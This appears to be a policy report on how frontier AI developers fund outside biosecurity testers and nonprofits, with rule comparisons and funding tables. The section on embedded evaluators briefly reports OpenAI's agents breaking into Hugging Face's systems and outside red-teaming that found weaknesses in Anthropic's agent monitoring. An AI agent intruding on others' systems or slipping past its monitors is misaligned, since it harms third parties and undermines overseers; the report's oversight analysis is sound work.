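Fifteen days after Apollo published its norms, the Frontier Model Forum named Apollo among the AI Safety Fund's grantees. The norms ban "miscellaneous grants" from organisations Apollo evaluates but don't mention pooled money, so whether the grant broke them depends on how one reads the ban.

Taken literally, the ban probably doesn't cover the grant. The fund makes no AI models for Apollo to evaluate, and the grant may not count as miscellaneous because it is for a specific project, building monitors for scheming agents. Apollo may also have applied for the money, or received it, long before it published the norms.

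The purpose of the ban supports the opposite conclusion. If Apollo wants to avoid depending on the goodwill of companies it may have to criticise, sending their money through a shared account only partly solves the problem. The defence based on the ban's literal wording was also stronger when the Meridian Institute ran the fund instead of the companies' own association.

The grant is probably too small to do harm, but Apollo should say which reading it follows. For instance, it could accept pooled money only when someone independent of the developers picks the recipients, and disclose each grant in its assessments of the contributors' models. It may also have other funding options, because the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which also support the fund, give to METR directly.

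### An assessor that takes no fee

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier developers' employees. This would rule out a grant to METR that an Anthropic engineer recommended from a donor-advised fund. Apollo's ban on money from organisations would not rule out such a grant. METR's policy would probably still allow an engineer's gift to a general pooled fund that later chose to fund METR.

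METR's funding policy used to be less strict. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an undated fundraising post for METR, Barnes said it was open to donations from individual laboratory employees, as long as these made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. Under the tighter rule, METR still raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is roughly four times the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio.

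Developers still give METR free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens". Barnes named this as a source of conflicting incentives. With $71 million, METR could presumably buy much of that use at list price, which would make it less indebted to the developers, but it could not buy access to models they don't sell.

One case suggests that an unpaid assessor can publish a harsh finding and keep its access. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report about AI speeding up AI research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion (METR 2026). It also criticised the sample size of a staff survey and Anthropic's framing of it. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and METR reviewed the next edition of the risk report that autumn. But Anthropic might have treated a paid assessor the same way, and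 METR is well known enough that dropping it would have caused a scandal, a protection that a smaller biology tester could not count on.

### What the new rules require

A tester's written policy binds only the tester, so the developer can respond by hiring someone more accommodating or by going without an assessment. A law can prohibit going without one, as Illinois has done for the largest developers.

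Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier AI developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The audits begin in 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). The word "retain" leaves the choice of auditor to the developer, which will presumably also pay.

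California's SB 813, which Kalkar and colleagues call the first framework of its kind in the country, lets assessors earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use a designated assessor. A companion measure, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models asks developers that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. What counts as independent was still unsettled in June 2026, when the EU AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on that question.

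| Rule or pledge | What it requires | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of the largest developers from 2028 | The developer | Presumably the developer |
| California SB 813 | Nothing from developers; assessors can apply for state designation | A developer that wants an assessment | Presumably that developer |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | The auditor's client | Presumably the client |
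| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must use qualified, independent outside evaluators | The developer | Presumably the developer |
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Employee-like access for outsiders, by voluntary pledge | The developer | Depends on the evaluator; METR takes no payment |

The Illinois audit will also be a limited check on biological risk. The law requires a developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor checking compliance could confirm that the developer had followed its plan for biological testing without testing a model's knowledge of viruses. A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within five months of one another, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to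 the version an assessor examined.

California's designation could exclude incompetent or obviously conflicted assessors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of those that qualify. Connecticut has gone slightly further with a pilot in which the state selects up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards.

### Evaluators inside the building

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator usually works in the company's offices and has much the same access to its internal systems, documents and staff as an employee. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work this way, but they represent a government, so the company can't remove them.

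Early trials were short. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved. After the pledges, the two groups spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

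Anthropic also made a deal with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as an example of a developer that commissions and pays for its own evaluation. They report that disputes over publishing had already arisen around the embedded schemes. Accenture has many other clients, so it would survive losing Anthropic, but consultancies usually hope to sell their clients more work.

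Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from these reports but not unfavourable findings, and would have to give reasons whenever it refused access. Serious problems would go to the developer's board. These terms would protect an evaluator better than most current contracts do.

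They would not help much with biological risk at first, because Charnock and colleagues concentrate on AI agents inside the company. A biologist with the same access could answer questions that SecureBio's April assessment left open, such as how often the filters catch a dangerous answer, or whether OpenAI changed anything after reading the report. But the biologist would also spend months around the people whose work was under examination. Friendly relations with them can soften a report as much as money can, and a ban on gifts would not prevent that.

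### Taking the choice away from the developer

Gujarat's experiment removed factories' choice of auditor and their control of the auditor's fee at the same time. Reformers have proposed ways to make each of these changes for AI.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pool money in an assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, would help start. This would stop any one developer from withholding a tester's fee. But if the Forum kept control, the fund would repeat the AI Safety Fund's weakness. A developer could also stop contributing.

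A compulsory levy would prevent a developer from paying less after a bad result. At 0.01% of revenue, a developer with sales of $50 billion a year would pay $5 million a year, enough for two novice trials like Active Site's and three benchmarks as expensive as the virology test. But a tester could still hope to sell the developer training data or advice, so a levy would work better with a ban like Apollo's on other money from the same company.

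A levy also doesn't settle who picks the tester. If a regulator or standards body assigned one, developers could not choose a tester for its leniency, and testers would have no reason to advertise it. This is harder in biology because there are few qualified testers. Suppose there were only three, and one had recently helped the developer filter its training data. The regulator would have two left to choose from, and the developer could build relationships with both. An assigned tester would also still need the developer's cooperation, and the developer may provide access late or supply a model that refuses half the questions.

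Longer agreements would ease testers' fear of losing the next job. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends that access terms be multi-year and in writing, including how renewal works. At the pace OpenAI has kept since April 2026, a three-year agreement would cover about 16 flagship releases, and only the last few would come while the tester was waiting to hear about renewal. The agreement would have to limit the grounds for ending it early, or the developer could drop the tester after the first harsh report. The same limits would also protect a bad tester, which is a reason to let an outsider decide whether the tester has failed.

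Public testing institutes don't need fees or customers. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a programme that the US standards agency NIST started in July 2026. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them on data that it keeps out of their training and publishes the results. This removes the commercial pressure and makes models easier to compare. But developers still decide whether to take part, and a government that wants its AI industry to win may not welcome a bad result either.

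Public institutes are also likely to publish less about biology than about other subjects. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart argues in a paper for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive data on biological and chemical hazards. That is sensible, though the public can learn very little as a result, as it did from CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5.

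None of these designs gives a tester the right to examine an unreleased model. Only a law can do that, and the laws passed so far mostly let developers decide who gets access. Even under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own licensed assessors. Congress could change that by having the Commerce Department, which would issue the licences, also assign the assessors and collect their fees.

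## Can developer money replace the donors who left?

Laboratories that sequence sewage and think tanks that work on the biological weapons treaty depend on donors, so better rules for choosing testers would not help them. By the end of 2022, Carnegie, Sloan, MacArthur and FTX had all stopped funding this work, though Carnegie has since made at least one grant. Developers and people linked to them now give more in a year than Carnegie and Sloan used to give together. But most of the money that outsiders can trace comes from a single grant, which lasts about a year and pays for only part of what the earlier donors supported.

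### The eight cases side by side

The table separates promised money from money already awarded, invested or spent. Even an awarded grant may arrive in instalments.

| Case | Pledged or planned | Awarded, invested or spent | Duration | Restriction | Who can withdraw it | Work it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 | None | OpenAI covered the costs; sum not public | A week of access | One assessment | OpenAI, by not hiring SecureBio again | Model testing |
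| Novice laboratory trial | None | $1.9 million in all; developers' share not public | Over a year | One trial | Nobody, since it is finished | Model testing |
| AI Safety Fund | Probably under $5 million left | Over $5 million in the second round, perhaps $1.8 million of it for biology | Up to a year per grant | Named projects | Any contributor can stop paying in | Mostly model testing |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for health and AI resilience | For biological threats, only the SecureBio grant in the next row | No end date | Varies by grant | The Foundation, until it commits to a grant | Detection so far |
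| SecureBio's detection grant | No promise of renewal | $17.2 million | About a year | Detection only | The Foundation can decline to renew | Detection |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | About $119 billion from founders; about $70 billion from staff, including the company's match | $2.7 billion to $4 billion in one round of staff gifts and matching; none traced to biology | No deadline | The donor's choice | Founders can revoke pledges; staff can delay grants | Unknown |
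| Valthos and Red Queen Bio | None | $45 million in two seed rounds; OpenAI's share not public | Until the companies spend it | Business purposes | OpenAI can sit out the next round | Threat analysis, antibody drugs |
| OpenAI's biodefence programme | Up to $1 million in credits, plus free model use of unknown value | $1 million across 14 grants on various subjects | Six months for the Nuclear Threat Initiative | Named projects | OpenAI can end model access | A legal study, tools for defenders |

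The biological grants whose size is known or easy to estimate come to about $19 million. SecureBio got $17.2 million of that. The AI Safety Fund's second round adds perhaps $1.8 million, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative got about $71,000 if OpenAI split its money equally. The total leaves out testing fees, the developers' share of the laboratory trial and OpenAI's investments, because those sums are private.

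Carnegie and Sloan together averaged about $5.6 million a year, so the developers give more, even after adjusting for inflation. They still give far less than Coefficient Giving, which expects to direct more than $100 million in 2026. If Coefficient Giving left too, current developer grants would replace less than a fifth of its money.

The pledges could change this quickly. One percent of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge would be $250 million. But the Foundation has not said how much of the pledge is for biology, so a nonprofit can't count on that money to hire a virologist.

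The bigger weakness of developer money is its short duration. Carnegie and Sloan each gave money for about a decade, while no developer grant for biology with a known length runs for much more than a year. FTX's fund is a closer comparison than Carnegie or Sloan because it also gave large sums quickly from wealth tied to one company.

### What each group of donors paid for

Good Ventures lists ten grants from September 2024 to March 2025, which give a rough picture of what Coefficient Giving supports. The table sorts them by title. Carnegie, Sloan and MacArthur did not break down their totals in the same way, so their column has examples instead of sums.

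| Type of work | Ten Coefficient Giving grants | Donors who left | Developers and people linked to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| General support | $9.8 million (42%) | No breakdown | None known |
| Mixed: fellowships, policy and running costs | $6.5 million (28%) | No breakdown | None known |
| Policy and advocacy | $2.6 million (11%) | A forum on biosecurity standards (MacArthur) | Nuclear Threat Initiative's legal study |
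| Treaty work | None | Inspections for the weapons treaty (Carnegie) | None known |
| Training | $0.25 million (1%) | Police (Sloan), biologists (Carnegie) | None known |
| Detection | $3.4 million (15%) | No breakdown | SecureBio's sequencing, Caltech's BioSentinel |
| Protective technology | $0.75 million (3%) | No breakdown | Red Queen Bio's antibodies, as an investment |
| Model testing | None | None known | SecureBio, Nemesys Insights, the novice trial and others |

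More of Coefficient Giving's money supports policy than the grant titles suggest. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which got $4.6 million in general support, exists to recommend policy to the US government. The Council on Strategic Risks, which got the mixed grant, is a think tank. Counting these two, Global Shield and Brown University's Pandemic Center, 59% of the money went to organisations that mainly work on policy. The sample is only ten grants, though, and without the Council's grant the figure would be 43%.

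The sums are also less exact than they look. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) lists $2.32 million for Global Shield, while Good Ventures' figure is $2.17 million. Another donor may have supplied the difference.

Model testing hardly appears in the older donors' grants because there were no capable models to test. SecureBio's AI programme began when developers wanted help finding out what their models could do in biology, according to its executive director in Donoughe's farewell post. Developers created the demand for this work rather than taking it over from a donor who had left.

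### What developers seldom fund

Developers readily pay for testing, and for defences that use AI or that a company can sell. The OpenAI Foundation has also funded outbreak detection, which OpenAI neither sells nor needs, through a grant to SecureBio. That grant shows that developers don't only pay for work that helps their business.

General support is harder to replace. The Foundation has given unrestricted money to hundreds of community groups, but SecureBio wanted its own grant restricted so that the money could not reach the people who test OpenAI's models. The restriction also means the grant can't pay those testers through a bad year, as general support could. Any organisation that both tests models and does other work faces this trade-off. A respirator charity could accept unrestricted money from a developer with much less risk.

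Treaty work costs little but has few private supporters. *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*, an earlier article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the annual budget of the biological weapons treaty's support unit at roughly $1 million. Open Philanthropy's largest biosecurity grantee had received $16 million in two years. SecureBio's new grant would cover the unit's budget for about 17 years, though governments might reasonably object to a company-linked foundation paying for treaty staff.

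Coefficient Giving's biosecurity page lists stronger international norms on biological weapons among its grantees' work. Carnegie, an earlier donor, has also returned to this area. In March 2026 the Brown University Pandemic Center (2026) announced a "significant grant" from Carnegie for policy work with African institutions, building on the centre's ties to partners that include the treaty's support unit. No developer is involved in funding this work.

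The gap is widest in advocacy for rules that would bind developers. No known developer grant pays a biosecurity group to campaign for compulsory outside testing, fines or the power to suspend a model. The model safety section of Taylor's plan for the OpenAI Foundation includes independent testing and "new and stronger industry standards", but not legislation. Standards can matter a great deal if a regulator adopts them, but until then a company can usually ignore them without being fined.

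There are partial counterexamples. OpenAI gave a grant to the Institute for Security and Technology two months after the institute had scrutinised its policy proposals, and the company has endorsed compulsory outside assessment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's study of information sharing could also lead to new duties for developers. The sums are modest, and a shortage of applicants doesn't explain why. Scientific American reports that more than 400 organisations applied for OpenAI's 14 grants, though many probably worked on other subjects.

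Anthropic's staff may be paying for tougher advocacy through donor-advised funds, where outsiders could not see it. Some campaigners would also refuse a developer's money because opponents could use it to question their motives, so the gap is partly the campaigners' choice.

Coefficient Giving can pay for this kind of work more easily. It has supported Blueprint Biosecurity's lobbying arm, and Coefficient Giving's 2026 call invites campaigns for enforceable DNA-screening laws. But most of the laws listed in the call would bind DNA sellers or change what governments buy, and it mentions policy frameworks for AI in biology only briefly. A nonprofit that wants to press for strict biological testing of AI models therefore can't assume that the biosecurity team will fund it. Coefficient Giving's separate AI programme, which made the Global Shield grant, may do more.

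### SecureBio's budget for one year

The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio covers about a year of work and adds to two grants from Coefficient Giving. One provides $4 million over three years for general support. The other provides $3.43 million for SecureBio's sequencing project, and the *SecureBio* grant page lists no end date for it.

Tax filings show some of SecureBio's other funding. Grantable's *Securebio Inc* lists about $4.6 million from eight American grantmakers in 2023 and 2024, including $1.9 million from Good Ventures. Sweetspot's *SECUREBIO INC*, an entry in a directory of government contractors, lists one federal award of $331,800. The estimate below assumes that the sequencing grant lasts two years and that the other grantmakers keep giving at their 2023–24 average. It counts the whole federal award in one year.

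| Source | Estimated income for the year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, detection | $17.20 million |
| Coefficient Giving, general support | $1.33 million |
| Coefficient Giving, detection | $1.72 million |
| Other grantmakers | $1.32 million |
| US government | $0.33 million |
| Total | $21.90 million |

On these figures, 79% of SecureBio's income comes from the OpenAI Foundation. In the 2023–24 filings, its largest donor, Good Ventures, supplied 42% of the recorded grants.

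The total leaves out income whose amount isn't public, such as the AI team's grants, licences and testing work, which Mueller and Donoughe mention. *SecureBio Selected to Develop Bio-Evals for the European Commission* (SecureBio, 2026) also describes three years of work for the EU's AI Office, in a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI. If all this added $5 million a year, the developer-linked share would be 64% with none of that money coming from developers and 83% with all of it coming from them.

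The filings show only $507,000 from Good Ventures in 2024, although Good Ventures dates the $4 million award to November of that year. Most of the award presumably arrived later or by another route, which is why awards and payments need separate columns. The filings also show $230,000 in 2024 from Vanguard Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, both of which run donor-advised funds. Some of that money could have come from AI company staff without the filings showing it.

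If the Foundation doesn't renew, SecureBio's estimated income falls from $21.9 million to $4.7 million. Most of the loss would fall on the detection division, whose estimated income would drop from $18.9 million to about $1.7 million. If Coefficient Giving's sequencing grant ends as well, SecureBio's income falls to about $3 million. The AI team would lose little income directly, though Mueller is responsible for both divisions.

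SecureBio could adjust to losing the funding more easily than one would expect from the totals. The laboratory could buy fewer supplies and go back to processing fewer samples. SecureBio would keep some of the gains from faster transport routes and better data processing after the funding ended. The cuts would still be severe if it had hired many people to run the larger system.

SecureBio also has little time to find replacement funding. Its talks with OpenAI and then the Foundation took about fifteen months, longer than the grant will last. If the grant ends in August 2027, an equally long search would have had to start in May 2026, before the grant began.

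Coefficient Giving is usually quicker, but sequencing is outside its core priorities. It closed its biosecurity call on 11 May 2026, isn't sure when it will hold another, and will apply a high bar to proposals in the meantime. Matching the Foundation's grant would take up to 17% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on the whole field in 2026.

### Whether other donors withdraw

Crowding out happens when a donor spends its money elsewhere because a richer donor has arrived. It can be partial. If other donors cut their support for outbreak detection by $5 million because of the Foundation's $17.2 million, the field would still gain $12.2 million.

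Coefficient Giving may have retreated from sequencing because the OpenAI Foundation was arriving, but a change in Coefficient Giving's own strategy better explains everything its call gave low priority. In March 2026, Taylor said that the Foundation would fund better detection, and Coefficient Giving's call, which closed two months later, gave detection a low priority. The same call also gave low priority to ultraviolet disinfection and threats to agriculture, which no developer was known to be funding.

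Other donors have been moving towards the field. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million through 2031 for security work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, after making $10 million in exploratory grants. Split equally among the three areas, the new money would give biotechnology less than $7 million a year, so it is more a useful addition than a replacement for Coefficient Giving.

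Hewlett is even paying for the kind of research that developers fund most readily. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a trial at the University of Virginia in which about 150 biology students will write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Researchers will randomly assign the students to use either a frontier model or a web search. Signature Science will score the protocols and try to carry them out without knowing which group wrote each one. This separates the quality of the advice from students' laboratory skill, which the earlier novice trial could not easily do. The trial still has a tie to the industry, because Signature Science has also worked on tests for Anthropic.

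A new donor can also draw in money from others. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top AI safety grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. A dollar from another donor can therefore let a grantee accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. If SecureBio similarly accepted no more than half its income from one donor, it would need $17.2 million from others to take the Foundation's whole grant, and in the estimate above it has $4.7 million from them.

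In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are adding to public money for a new biosecurity laboratory. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are contributing about £200 million, none of it in cash. Only the government's £100 million can pay for scientists and equipment. The government has not given a start date or said how many years its money will cover.

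There is little sign so far that developers are driving other donors away, but the evidence is thin because the OpenAI Foundation's grant is only a few months old and donors who decide to stay out rarely announce it. Detection is the area to watch, because crowding out would become more plausible if Coefficient Giving and others let their sequencing grants lapse while their total spending grew.

### Donors who could all lose money at once

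A nonprofit with several donors is usually safer than a nonprofit with one. Suppose a nonprofit has three donors, and each has a 20% chance of ending its support in a given year. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 0.8%. If all three stop giving whenever AI share prices crash, and a crash has a 20% chance of happening, the chance of losing all three is 20%. For real donors, the chance is somewhere between these two figures.

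The main private donors to biological risk work have some exposure to AI shares. This is true of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and staff, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main donors to Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and Tuna's early Anthropic stake now belongs to a nonprofit, but its value could still affect how much they can give.

Most of Moskovitz's fortune came from his early stake in Facebook, now Meta, according to Newsio. Meta also builds frontier models, but it earns its money from advertising and would probably survive an AI crash better than OpenAI or Anthropic. Good Ventures' $30 million for OpenAI from 2017 was a donation, so it doesn't expose Good Ventures to such a crash.

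Fortune (2025) reports that FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and that the stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy could invite the stranded grantees to apply because its money did not come from cryptocurrency. But a crash in AI shares could make the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's staff and Coefficient Giving poorer at the same time, and each would then be less able to rescue the others' grantees.

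A nonprofit with donors at both OpenAI and Anthropic would have some protection against a setback at one company. If customers left OpenAI for Claude, for example, OpenAI's shares might fall while Anthropic's rose. An outbreak traced to any AI model would be more likely to hurt both companies, because governments could restrict the whole industry.

Hewlett, Carnegie and governments offer better protection because their money doesn't depend mainly on one AI developer, although a severe crash would hurt them too. SecureBio has little support of that kind. In the estimate above, about 92% of its income comes from the OpenAI Foundation or Coefficient Giving, leaving at most $1.65 million a year from everyone else.
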